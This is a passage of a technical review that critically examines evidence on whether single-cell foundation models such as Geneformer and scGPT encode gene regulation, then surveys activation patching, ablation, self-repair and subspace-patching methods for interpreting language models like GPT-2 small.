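| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Share of cells with no detected RNA from the gene | 0.81 | 0.797 |
| Average expression | 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| The three gene-level features combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to them | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The K562 figures for single gene-level features come from an analysis of 151 perturbations, in which correlation scored 0.696. The RPE1 figure for attention comes from layer 15.

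Attention could predict responses less well than variance and still add information that variance lacks. To test this, Kendiukhov fitted logistic regressions to 559,720 pairs of a silenced gene and a measured gene, 2.8 per cent of which were real responses. On perturbations held out from fitting, adding attention to the gene-level features changed the AUROC by −0.0004, and adding correlation changed it by −0.002. The results were similar with decision trees, and when the held-out pairs involved new measured genes as well as new perturbations.

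In RPE1 cells, attention scored clearly higher than correlation, but the gene-level features scored higher than both, and attention again added nothing to them. Attention's advantage over correlation seems to come from tracking more closely which genes respond easily. Comparing only those two scores could therefore lead a researcher to conclude, wrongly, that attention had captured regulation that correlation misses. The advantage also depends on the data, since attention scored lower than correlation in the Adamson screen (0.55 against 0.65).

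A further test on K562 cells paired each responding gene with five non-responding genes of similar average expression, variance and detection rate. Within these matched sets, attention still had an AUROC of 0.609, yet adding it to the gene-level features did not improve prediction. These results are hard to reconcile, because if the matching had worked perfectly, the gene-level features would have been useless and a score with an AUROC of 0.609 should have improved on them. The matching may have left differences in those features that still helped predict which genes respond. Or attention may rank genes usefully within each perturbation, but on a scale that varies between perturbations, in which case regressions fitted across all of them would understate what attention contributes.

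*Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026), the journal version, adds a check that the method can find regulation where it exists. In simulated cells with a planted network of 300 genes, adding scores for pairs of genes raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. But the simulation gave every gene the same variance, which removed the best gene-level predictor, so the check shows that the method detects a strong signal when other features predict little. In the real data, a signal would have to improve on features that already reach an AUROC of 0.895.

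The regressions are good evidence against using attention to predict which genes will respond to a knockdown, but they don't settle whether attention reflects direct regulation. As Kendiukhov points out, knocking down a gene may barely change another gene it directly regulates, because feedback compensates for the loss. A knockdown also changes many genes indirectly.

### How much agreement with known regulation survives

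Kendiukhov tested for direct regulation by comparing attention with TRRUST itself. The AUROC for distinguishing TRRUST's pairs from other pairs rose from 0.558 at Geneformer's first layer to a peak of 0.750 at layer 15, compared with 0.649 for correlation. Agreement with a database of physical interactions between proteins instead fell from a peak at the first layer. The TRRUST comparison used only 175 pairs, but the pattern suggests that the model's layers do different things.

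It is less clear how much of this agreement reflects regulation, because the study controls for expression in two ways and gets very different results. Removing whatever each gene's expression can explain separately eliminates about 76 per cent of the above-chance agreement, with the AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.54. Removing only the correlation between the two genes in a pair leaves 97 per cent of the association. These results are compatible because the two analyses control for different things.

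A model might give high attention to any strongly expressed gene, and TRRUST might contain many such genes because biologists have studied them most. Attention would then agree with TRRUST even if the model had learned nothing about regulation. Correcting for the correlation within each pair would leave most of this agreement, while correcting for each gene's expression would remove it. The 97 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that attention doesn't merely copy pairwise co-expression, but weak evidence that it captures regulation. The figure also counts against the preprint's title. The supplement describes gene-level features as the main confounder, and the journal version's full title refers to them instead of co-expression.

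A comparison with rewired versions of the TRRUST network supports the same conclusion. The rewiring shuffles the links but keeps each transcription factor's number of targets. Attention scored about 0.63 against the rewired networks and 0.66 against the real one, so most of its success came from identifying genes with many links. Only a small, barely significant part came from identifying the right partners.

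The strongest evidence for regulatory information in attention comes from the journal version's analysis of nine transcription factors, each with at least four known targets. For each factor separately, Kendiukhov tested whether attention ranked its targets above other genes. The average AUROC was 0.654 at layer 13, and all nine factors scored above 0.5. Because each factor was tested separately, the result can't be explained by attention merely identifying regulators with many targets. However, the analysis did not match targets with non-targets of similar expression, so expression differences could still explain the result, as they explained most of the agreement in the larger test.

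### Removing the heads that look regulatory

None of this shows whether the model uses the heads whose attention resembles regulation. To test this, Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by their agreement with TRRUST, set the output of selected heads to zero, and recalculated the AUROC for predicting responses to knockdowns. In other runs, Kendiukhov removed all the heads in a layer or the output of MLP layers.

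| Part removed | Loss of AUROC from 0.704 |
|---|---|
| 20 heads that agree best with TRRUST | 0.0003 |
| 50 heads that agree best with TRRUST | 0.0021 |
| 20 random heads | 0.0071 |
| 50 random heads | 0.0002 |
| All heads in layer 14 | 0.0000 |
| MLP in layer 15 | 0.0000 |
| MLPs in layers 13 to 15 | 0.0000 |
| MLP in layer 8 | 0.0053 |

Removing the 50 heads that agree best with TRRUST had no significant effect, while removing 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory-looking heads are less important than random ones. But removing 50 random heads reduced performance even less than removing the 50 chosen ones, which suggests the opposite. The difference at 20 heads may simply reflect which random heads were drawn.

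A more serious problem is that the AUROC is still calculated from attention weights, not from Geneformer's predictions of responses to knockdowns. The preprint's methods don't name the layer that supplies these weights after an ablation, but it is probably layer 13, because the starting value of 0.704 matches the layer-13 result on the same number of perturbations. A transformer computes its layer-13 attention weights from the output of layer 12, before it runs the layer-13 MLP or layers 14 and 15. If the score does come from layer 13, removing any of those later components cannot change it.

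The table fits this explanation very well. The three interventions that act after layer 13's attention left the score unchanged to four decimal places, while removing the MLP in layer 8 lowered it. If the score comes from layer 13, interventions later in the model could not have changed it, so the three zeros are not evidence about what the model uses. The same applies to every regulatory-looking head in a later layer, of which there are probably many, because agreement with TRRUST peaks at layers 15 and 16.

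Kendiukhov ran an intervention-fidelity check, which measures how much an edit changes the model's activations (its internal numbers), so that researchers don't mistake an edit that did nothing for evidence that a component is unimportant. All six interventions in the check changed the activations. But removing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 changed them most and did not change the score at all, while removing the MLP in layer 8 changed them least and lowered the score. A fidelity check is only useful here if it confirms that the edit affects the quantity being scored.

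Another result from the check suggests the opposite. Interfering with the regulatory-looking heads changed Geneformer's final output 23 times as much as interfering with the same number of random heads. That output is the model's guesses about hidden genes, which it was trained to make. These heads appear to matter more than others for that task, although part of the difference may arise because heads in late layers are closer to the output.

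The journal version adds an experiment on scGPT in which removing a head can affect attention in all later layers. The score, agreement with TRRUST, started at about 0.8. Removing the 20 heads that agreed best with TRRUST lowered it by 0.039 in immune cells, 0.046 in kidney cells and 0.101 in brain cells. Removing 20 random heads lowered it by an average of 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067 respectively, with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05 between draws. This is better evidence that the regulatory-looking heads have no special role, though the draws vary too much to exclude a moderate one. Unlike in the Geneformer result, removing the heads clearly lowered the score.

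Kendiukhov also compared the effects of interventions inside scGPT with those of real gene perturbations in four datasets. After correction for confounders and multiple testing, only one dataset showed a significant correlation, of 0.20. In T cells, a correlation of −0.33 shrank to almost zero after correction for confounders. Interventions on single components are also hard to interpret here, because their separate effects often did not add up to the total effect.

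### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Attention weights control how information moves between genes, but the information itself is in the residual stream. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, looked for regulation there. A model may represent more properties than its vectors have dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites each activation vector x as a combination of a few items from a long list:

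features = the 32 largest values of W₁(x − μ) + b, with all others set to zero

reconstruction = W₂ × features + μ

Here μ is the average activation vector. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b until the reconstruction is close to x. For each layer of Geneformer, the autoencoder represented each vector of 1,152 numbers using at most 32 of 4,608 features. Because so few can be active at a time, each feature tends to respond to a limited set of genes, which makes it easier to interpret.

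The autoencoders extracted 82,525 features across Geneformer's 18 layers and 24,527 across scGPT's 12. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and looked for shared entries in databases of pathways, protein interactions and regulation. About 52 per cent of Geneformer's features and 31 per cent of scGPT's had at least one significant match. One feature in an early Geneformer layer responds most to CDK1, CDC20 and other genes involved in cell division.

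These matches show that the features group genes in biologically sensible ways, but co-expression could also produce such groups, since genes in the same pathway are often active together. The study doesn't report the same analysis for a Geneformer with random weights, which would show how many matches depend on training. It also describes the features as 82,525 concepts packed into 1,152 dimensions, but that total combines separate lists from 18 layers, and the size of each list was a design choice.

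To test whether the features affect the model's output, Kendiukhov set 50 of them to zero, one at a time, at layer 11 of Geneformer. The output changed more for genes in the feature's matched pathway than for other genes, with a median ratio of 2.36. This difference is partly a result of how the test works. A feature is labelled according to the genes that activate it most, and setting it to zero changes the activations only where it was active, so the edit acts mainly on those same genes. To show a regulatory link, an edit at one gene's position would have to change the output for a different gene that the first one regulates. The same test on scGPT gave a median ratio of 0.98, but it used a placeholder in place of real expression values, so the result is weak evidence about that model.

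Kendiukhov contrasts this result with the null results for heads and MLPs, and infers that the model's biological computations are in features rather than whole components. But the two experiments measured different outcomes. The feature test measured the model's output, and interfering with whole components changed that output too.

The test most relevant to regulation used cells in which researchers had silenced one of 100 genes, including 48 transcription factors in TRRUST. Kendiukhov ran these cells through Geneformer and looked for features that responded differently than in control cells. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes, but the changed features corresponded to the factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors. With autoencoders trained on several tissues as well as K562 cells, the best result was 5 of 48. Five factors gained a match and three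 lost one, so the increase looks more like random variation than improvement.

The study attributes the low rate to a limit of Geneformer's representations, but it could have other causes. There were only 20 cells for each silenced gene, and on average fewer than three features changed, which left few chances of a match. TRRUST is also incomplete, and some of its links will be inactive in K562 cells. To judge the result of 3 in 48, we would need to know how many of these factors have known targets that stand out in the measured expression of the same 20 cells. If the number were also about three, the model would have preserved all the regulatory information in these cells, whereas if it were 30, the model would have lost most of it.

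### A simulated network with known regulation

Incomplete databases are much less of a problem when researchers create the regulatory network themselves. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, simulated cells with 128 genes, each regulated by ten others. Apart from random noise, expression changes over time according to

rate of change of x = A x + b + γ

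where x lists the expression of all genes, A contains the strength of every regulatory link, b sets the baseline, and γ is zero except at the perturbed gene. The direct effects of a perturbation on other genes are then the entries of Aγ. To find the total effect, including indirect ones, we set the rate of change to zero and solve for x. The perturbation shifts the average state by −A⁻¹γ.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues trained a small version of scGPT on 8 million unperturbed simulated cells. They then fed its cell embeddings into STATE's State Transition network, which predicts perturbed cells from sets of control cells, and trained the two together on a million perturbed cells and additional controls. The combined model distinguished perturbations well, with a centroid accuracy of 0.962, but its error over all genes was larger than that of the perturbed mean.

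They then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network from a predicted expression value and divides that value among the inputs according to how much each contributed. This gives two possible measures of regulation. The first is how much the perturbation label contributed to each gene's prediction. The second is how much the perturbed gene's own expression in the control cell contributed, which depends on how scGPT processes that gene.

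In the simulated data, comparing perturbed cells with controls revealed far more than either measure did. The contribution of the perturbation label identified direct targets about as well as the model's predicted expression changes did. The contribution of the gene's own expression also identified direct targets. It matched the true network modestly but significantly better than it matched any of 999 rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of regulators and targets. This contribution did not show whether the effects were positive or negative, or how large the total effects were.

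So a model of this kind can contain some real regulatory structure that a suitable method can detect. But this model's training data included perturbations of every gene, and Geneformer's did not. The scGPT part was also trained on the perturbation data, so the result doesn't show that training on unperturbed cells alone would have been enough.

Early in training, the contribution of the perturbation label already identified direct targets better than it did in untrained models with random weights, while the predicted expression changes were no better at this than those of untrained models. The model's internal computation therefore contained regulatory information before its predictions did, which is another reason to look inside the model.

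Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also imitated the usual situation in biology, in which researchers know only part of the network. For each perturbation, they considered only the six genes that changed most and used the direct targets among them as the known answers. All the measures beat randomly chosen targets and scores taken from the wrong perturbation, but none did significantly better than on the rewired networks. The measures had identified genes that respond strongly, without separating direct targets from other genes. Researchers studying real cells with only the two easier controls would have reported a success.

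### Absent knowledge or inadequate methods

These results could mean that the models have learned little about regulation, or that researchers have looked for it in the wrong way. There is good evidence that attention weights are a poor guide to what a model computes. To compare methods for explaining how models identify cell types, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues altered input genes in the order of importance each method gave them and measured how the prediction changed. On their scale, where higher is better, relevance propagation scored about 5 for scGPT, a method that combines attention across layers scored 0.9, and random rankings scored near 0. In two models built from language models, the attention method did no better than random.

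Reading attention more carefully has not helped much so far. Kendiukhov proposes grouping cells by state and scoring each group separately, and reports that this recovers known links up to 1.85 times as well, but according to the preprint's supplement, that ratio comes from simulated data. On real Geneformer attention, grouping left the best layer's AUROC unchanged at 0.694 and improved no layer's by more than 0.060. Measuring the similarity of the information two genes receive through attention worked worse than using the attention weights themselves.

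The main reason to doubt that these models contain regulatory structure is how they learn, more than the failed searches for it. As in the two-gene example, snapshots alone may not be enough to tell which gene drives which. Thousands of genes provide more clues to direction, but training a model to fill in hidden genes rewards any correlation that helps, causal or not. It would therefore be surprising if Geneformer had learned in detail which genes regulate which. It could more easily have learned which genes belong together, and the pathway features are consistent with this.

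The searches are less conclusive. They make it unlikely that anyone can read a useful regulatory network directly from attention weights, but several of the null results would probably have looked the same if the model did contain regulation. Researchers could test the methods on a model that must contain it. They could train a model on simulated cells and choose one that correctly predicts the effects of perturbing genes that were never perturbed in training, including genes whose effects resemble none it had seen. If attention scores and sparse features failed to reveal the network in that model, their failure in Geneformer would be weak evidence that Geneformer lacks one. The simulated model above doesn't meet this standard, since it could have stored a separate response for each of the 128 genes.

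Testing whether a score identifies the direction of regulation would remove much of the confounding in real data. When one transcription factor regulates another but not the reverse, a score that captures regulation should be higher for the real direction. Unlike attention, which can differ between directions, correlation is the same in both, so it would do no better than chance. If each factor appeared equally often as regulator and as target, its expression level would not help predict the direction either.

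Interventions could test whether the model uses such a link. Researchers could delete a regulator from the input and compare how the predictions change for its known targets and for other genes that have similar expression and are equally correlated with the regulator. If the predictions for the targets changed more, researchers could then remove model components that act before the prediction and see which removals eliminate the difference. A network with random weights should show no such difference. If Geneformer also showed no difference, but the same procedure succeeded on the simulated model, the better explanation would be that Geneformer lacks the link.

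## Patching and ablating components of language models

The experiments that removed attention heads from Geneformer used a method from language-model research. Such experiments are easier to control in language models because a researcher can write two prompts that differ in one known respect and then trace where in the network that difference matters.

### Copying an activation between two prompts

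GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, became a standard test case after Wang and colleagues published a detailed account in 2022 of the 26 heads that seem to perform it. The best known are the name movers, which raise the logit of the correct name.

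Changing one word gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer becomes "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe how to compare two such prompts:

1. Run the model on one prompt, the source, and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the other prompt, the base, but overwrite the output of one component, such as a head, with its saved value from the source.
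3. Let the later layers continue from the altered state, and compare the output with that of the ordinary base run.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here logit(Mary) − logit(John). Suppose it is 3 on the first (clean) prompt and −3 on the second (corrupted) prompt. Copying a head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run, called noising, might lower the difference from 3 to 1, an effect of 2. Copying the head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, called denoising, might raise the difference from −3 to −2, an effect of 1. The same head can therefore get two different scores on the same two prompts.

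*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) finds that results are sensitive to details of the method, and recommends measuring the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John". A component that raises both logits equally leaves this difference unchanged, so the measure isolates the choice between the names. Probabilities are harder to compare because, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can mislead. The corrupted run strongly favours "John", so a patch that merely damages the model may reduce that preference and look like a partial recovery of "Mary". Checking each name's logit separately helps to catch this.

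The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. Both prompts here call for a name, so patching between them won't reveal components that only detect that a name should come next. Both also repeat a name, so researchers use a corrupted prompt with three different names to find the heads that detect repetition.

### What ablation puts in a component's place

Ablating a component is meant to remove its contribution, but later layers still need some value in place of its output. Each common choice of value rests on an assumption.

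| Ablation | Replacement | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Zero means "no information" |
| Mean | The component's average over a dataset | The average is neutral, and later layers handle it normally |
| Resample | The component's activation on another prompt | The other prompt lacks the information under study |

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for most activations. If a neuron's activation always lies between 8 and 10, zero is an off-distribution value. The average can be off-distribution too. If a neuron is at 0 on half of all prompts and at 10 on the rest, its average is 5, which no prompt produces. Resampling uses a real activation from another prompt, but a randomly chosen prompt may happen to carry the same information. If the other prompt is the corrupted one, resample ablation is the same as noising.

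An ablation can even reverse a signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how models judge whether a statement is true. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one, so that the midpoint, 4, favours neither. On the true statement, they would describe any replacement value v by its distance from the midpoint, measured in units of half the gap:

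dose = (v − 4) / 2

The neuron's ordinary activation has a dose of 1, and its activation on the false statement has a dose of −1. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which replaces the signal for "true" with a signal for "false" at twice the normal strength. If the neuron's average activation over the dataset is 5, mean ablation gives a dose of 0.5 and leaves half the signal in place. The dose also varies between pairs of statements, so the average effect of an ablation may combine weakened signals with reversed ones.

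### Sufficient and necessary components

Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain that behaviour. Both results hold only for the chosen prompts and with the rest of the network left as it is.

Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show the limits of finding that a component is sufficient. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", even though the head is essential, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the head's contribution. Noising does reveal the head's role, since corrupting its output breaks the completion.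 Restoring an answer by denoising a late component therefore shows that the information passes through that component, but doesn't show that it computed the answer by itself.

Testing components one at a time is misleading when two of them can do the same job. Suppose an output is 1 if component A or component B works, and 0 if neither does. Removing either one alone changes nothing because the other still works, but removing both changes the output to 0. A researcher who ranked components by the effect of removing each one would put A and B at the bottom, along with components that do nothing.

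Shapley values avoid this error by dividing the credit among the components. To calculate them, we add the components in every possible order and average what each one contributes. Whichever of A and B comes first contributes 1, and the other adds nothing. Each therefore averages one half, and the two shares add up to the whole effect.

Kendiukhov gives a formula for the gap between a component's separate effect and its Shapley value:

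separate effect − Shapley value = −Σ μ(S) / |S|

The sum runs over every group S of two or more components that includes the given component. |S| is the size of the group, and μ(S) is the part of the group's joint effect that does not come from its smaller subgroups. In the example, removing both components lowers performance by 1 and removing either alone has no effect, so μ for the pair is 1. The formula gives a gap of −1/2, which is the measured effect of 0 minus the Shapley value of 1/2.

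A Shapley value still doesn't show how components work together. If the output needs both A and B, the values are again one half each.

| | Output needs A or B | Output needs A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing one | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from restoring one after removing both | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first and third rows distinguish the two cases, which is a good reason to patch in both directions. Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for most networks. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form more than 10⁴³ possible sets, so researchers have to estimate the values from a sample.

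### Self-repair

Language models contain components that partly compensate for one another. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer, another attention layer's effect on the output increased. This puzzled them because models are never ablated in ordinary use, so compensating for ablation would seem to have no benefit. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the compensation in that study as about 70% of the lost contribution, in which case ablation would reveal only about 30% of the layer's contribution.

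Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single heads. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), they ablated heads of the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete. They attributed part of the self-repair to a rescaling step, which can compensate without any backup component. Removing a large contribution can shorten the vector in the residual stream, and rescaling then enlarges what is left.

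In the Mary and John task, rescaling is not the main explanation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed GPT-2 small's three main name movers. The average logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. To check that the backups were responsible, they removed the name movers again but held the backups' outputs at their original values, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

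In the intact model, a backup that does nothing until another component fails looks exactly like an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues therefore ranked heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grew after the three name mover heads were removed. This ranking identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the AUROC was only about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model performs. However, the method requires knowing the main components in advance. The ranking's average correlation with measured repair across several groups of heads was also only 0.12, which makes it a weak guide outside the case where it works best.

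Ahmad and colleagues doubt that ablation switches anything on. They gradually weakened and then reversed a model's signal for "true" or "false", and measured the contribution of components in later layers. Within the range of natural activations, most contributions followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

When γ is negative, the component counteracts the signal. If its own value is 1 and γ is −2, it contributes −1 at the normal dose of 1, 1 when the signal is removed (a dose of 0), and 3 when the signal is reversed (a dose of −1). A researcher who compared only the first two doses might think that a backup had started working, even though the component responded to the signal in the same way at all three.

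Across four models, 68 of the 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted results at intermediate doses that Ahmad and colleagues had not used to fit them. This is good evidence of gradual responses, but it comes from a single task with a one-word answer, and they had selected components whose outputs were related to words for truth and falsity. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test in the Mary and John circuit followed a line, all with negative slopes. The backups in Gong and colleagues' experiment were also somewhat active beforehand, contributing 0.57.

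A component that always counteracts a signal is part of how the model handles ordinary prompts, but one that acts only after an ablation is not. Researchers can tell the two apart with a series of partial ablations, but not with a single ablation.

### Effects that do not add up

One way to detect interactions is to add up the effects of intervening on each component separately and compare the sum with the effect of intervening on all of them together. Kendiukhov calls the difference R and, to allow for measurement noise, reports a lower bound on its size:

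lower bound = max(0, |R| − 1.96 × standard error of R)

Suppose the total effect is 1, the separate effects add up to 0.2, and the standard error is 0.04. Then R is 0.8 and its lower bound is about 0.72, so the separate effects leave at least about 72 per cent of the total effect unexplained.

In single-cell transformers, the lower bound was positive in 10 of 16 pairs of runs, with a median of 0.725 of the total effect. Kendiukhov then estimated that about 7 per cent of component pairs could keep their order in the ranking despite such interactions under the mildest assumption about the resulting bias, and 0.3 per cent under stronger assumptions. Sixteen pairs of runs is a small sample, and the ratio can be large simply because the total effect is small. The measurements also come only from biological models, so they don't establish how large interactions are in language models.

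Additivity is worth checking because some methods depend on it. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues note that several methods save computation by patching many components at once and then estimating the effect of each. Those estimates depend on the effect of patching a set being roughly the sum of the separate effects.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured interactions in language models directly. They define a component's interaction with the rest of the model as its noising effect minus its denoising effect. The head in the first example had effects of 2 and 1, so its interaction is 2 − 1 = 1, meaning it matters more when the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt. When the output needs A or B, the interaction is 0 − 1 = −1, so a negative value can indicate redundancy.

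They prove an upper limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in everything that bypasses it) × (maximum curvature)

The changes are the distances between clean and corrupted activations. Curvature measures how far the later computation departs from a linear function. If the computation were linear, the interaction would be zero. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six heads' activations from their clean to their corrupted values, the interactions grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

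Prompts that resemble each other should therefore give more consistent rankings, and they did. In GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. However, using only similar prompts can miss relevant heads. Swapping the names leaves one name repeated, so four heads that help detect the repetition dropped out of the top 26 in the noising ranking.

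The two scores can differ widely for the same head. Restoring one name mover alone in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did. Corrupting it alone in the clean run lowered the difference by just 0.294, ranking it twelfth. Heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Restoring one of them alone had almost no effect, because later heads also need clean inputs to use its output.

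Groups of heads can also interact in ways that their separate effects don't predict. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the known circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. With the circuit intact, the other 118 heads helped the model choose "Mary", and ablating them lowered the difference by 1.44. With the circuit already ablated, those same heads pushed the model toward the wrong name, and ablating them raised the difference by 1.08.

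Their results also complicate the account of backups. They ablated the name movers by substituting activations from prompts with three unrelated names. Afterward, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect as before, while another backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Gong and colleagues removed heads in a different way and measured different effects, so the findings may be compatible, but which heads count as backups apparently depends on the experiment.

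Researchers can reduce these problems by testing sets of components. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a method that removes and restores the same set of heads, in both patching directions, so that its scores include interactions within the set. Finding the right set is still hard because there are so many candidates. Artificial test cases may make the problem look easier than it is. Some benchmarks use transformers compiled from explicit instructions, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interactions in 99 of 129 such models.

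### Averages that hide subgroups

Most of these figures are averages over many prompts, and an average can hide that a component matters for only some of them. In the Mary and John task, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be completed with "Mary", so the names come in the order Mary, John, John, Mary, which researchers write as ABBA. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary went", the order is BABA. Suppose that ablating a feature lowers the logit difference by 2 on every BABA prompt but doesn't change it on ABBA prompts. On an even mixture of the two, the average drop is 1, the same as if ablating the feature lowered the difference by 1 on every prompt.

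*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for the task as a whole. Its activations showed that it was involved only in BABA prompts. The feature does affect the model, but it would have been a mistake to give it a role in the general mechanism. The note also describes a similar problem with steering vectors, where the average rose smoothly while a sizeable share of examples moved in the wrong direction.

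The note recommends reporting the variance of an effect beside its mean. A large variance shows that the effect differs across prompts but not why. Splitting the data by a suspected factor, such as ABBA versus BABA prompts, can show why if the researcher chose the factor in advance, because trying many splits would turn up some differences by chance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues counted individual cases. Ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of their 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few extreme pairs did not produce that result.

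### Certified estimates

Researchers also often check the results while an experiment is running and stop once they seem clear. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval does not account for this, and each extra check is another chance to mistake a random fluctuation for a real effect. Asiaee proposed a statistical procedure that accounts for these repeated checks in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (July 2026).

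The researcher first specifies a score between 0 and 1, the population of prompts, and the population of interventions. For patching, the score can be the share of the clean behaviour that a patch recovers:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In the first example, denoising the head raised the logit difference from −3 to −2, out of a gap of 6, so the recovery is 1/6. Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. The procedure then gives an interval for the average score at each sample size. With a probability of at least 95 per cent, all of these intervals contain the true average, however often the researcher checks and whenever the experiment stops.

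The simplest version has a half-width of

√(log(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

After 2,000 tests, the half-width is 0.070. A similar calculation gives 0.030 if the experimenter commits in advance to looking only once, after exactly 2,000 tests. A more elaborate version that uses the observed variance of the scores reduced the half-width to about 0.005 in Asiaee's GPT-2 small experiments.

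The procedure also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. If one type of intervention makes up 10 per cent of the specified population but 40 per cent of the tests, researchers weight each of its results by 1/4 so that the estimate still applies to the specified population. A researcher who tests many components and reports the best one needs a further correction, such as dividing the permitted 5 per cent error by the number of components.

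Asiaee applied the method to several circuits for the Mary and John task. Restoring three name movers in the corrupted run recovered an estimated 96 per cent of the clean behaviour, and 110 tests were enough to certify an average above 90 per cent. But when Gong and colleagues removed the three main name movers from the intact model, the logit difference fell by only 11 per cent. The two studies used different procedures, but together their results suggest that these heads are nearly sufficient but far from necessary, as in the case where the output needs A or B. Certifying that a set of heads is sufficient therefore does not certify that it is necessary, or vice versa.

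The guarantee also depends heavily on which interventions are sampled. In a separate experiment, Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with simplified versions of it, while swapping parts of their internal states between images. One simplified version agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time when each part had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent.

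Certification does not reveal subgroups either, since a certified average recovery of 0.5 may mean full recovery on half the prompts and none on the rest. Asiaee acknowledges that it also cannot establish that the chosen score captures the mechanism of interest. A patch could reliably restore "Mary" through a hidden pathway that plays no part in ordinary runs, and more tests would only make the estimate of the patch's effect more precise.

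## Interventions that succeed through pathways the model does not normally use

A hidden pathway is a route through a network that is inactive on natural inputs but that an intervention can activate. A patch that works through one may consistently change the output exactly as the researcher predicted, yet reveal little about how the model normally reaches its answer. Any edit that puts the network into an unfamiliar state could have this effect. The best-studied cases are patches that replace only part of an activation vector.

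### Patching along one direction

The patches described so far replaced the whole output of a head or layer. But a model may encode a property along a direction that runs across many neurons. To change only that property, researchers use a subspace patch, which replaces the part of the vector that lies along a chosen direction, or in a subspace of several directions, and keeps the rest. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the patch for a direction v of length 1 as

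patched state = base + (v · source − v · base) v

The patched state has the source's value along v and the base's values in every perpendicular direction.

They show what can go wrong with a tiny network that returns its input x:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 2 × h2 + h3

The network uses h3 to carry x to the output. We run it on x = 1 (the base) and patch in values from a run on x = 3 (the source). Along the direction (h1 + h2)/√2, the source value is 3/√2 and the base value is 1/√2, so the difference is √2. Adding √2 times this unit direction to the base activations raises h1 and h2 by 1 each. The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as if we had patched h3.

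| Patched from x = 3 into x = 1 | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| h1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2, each separately replaced | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction (h1 + h2)/√2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

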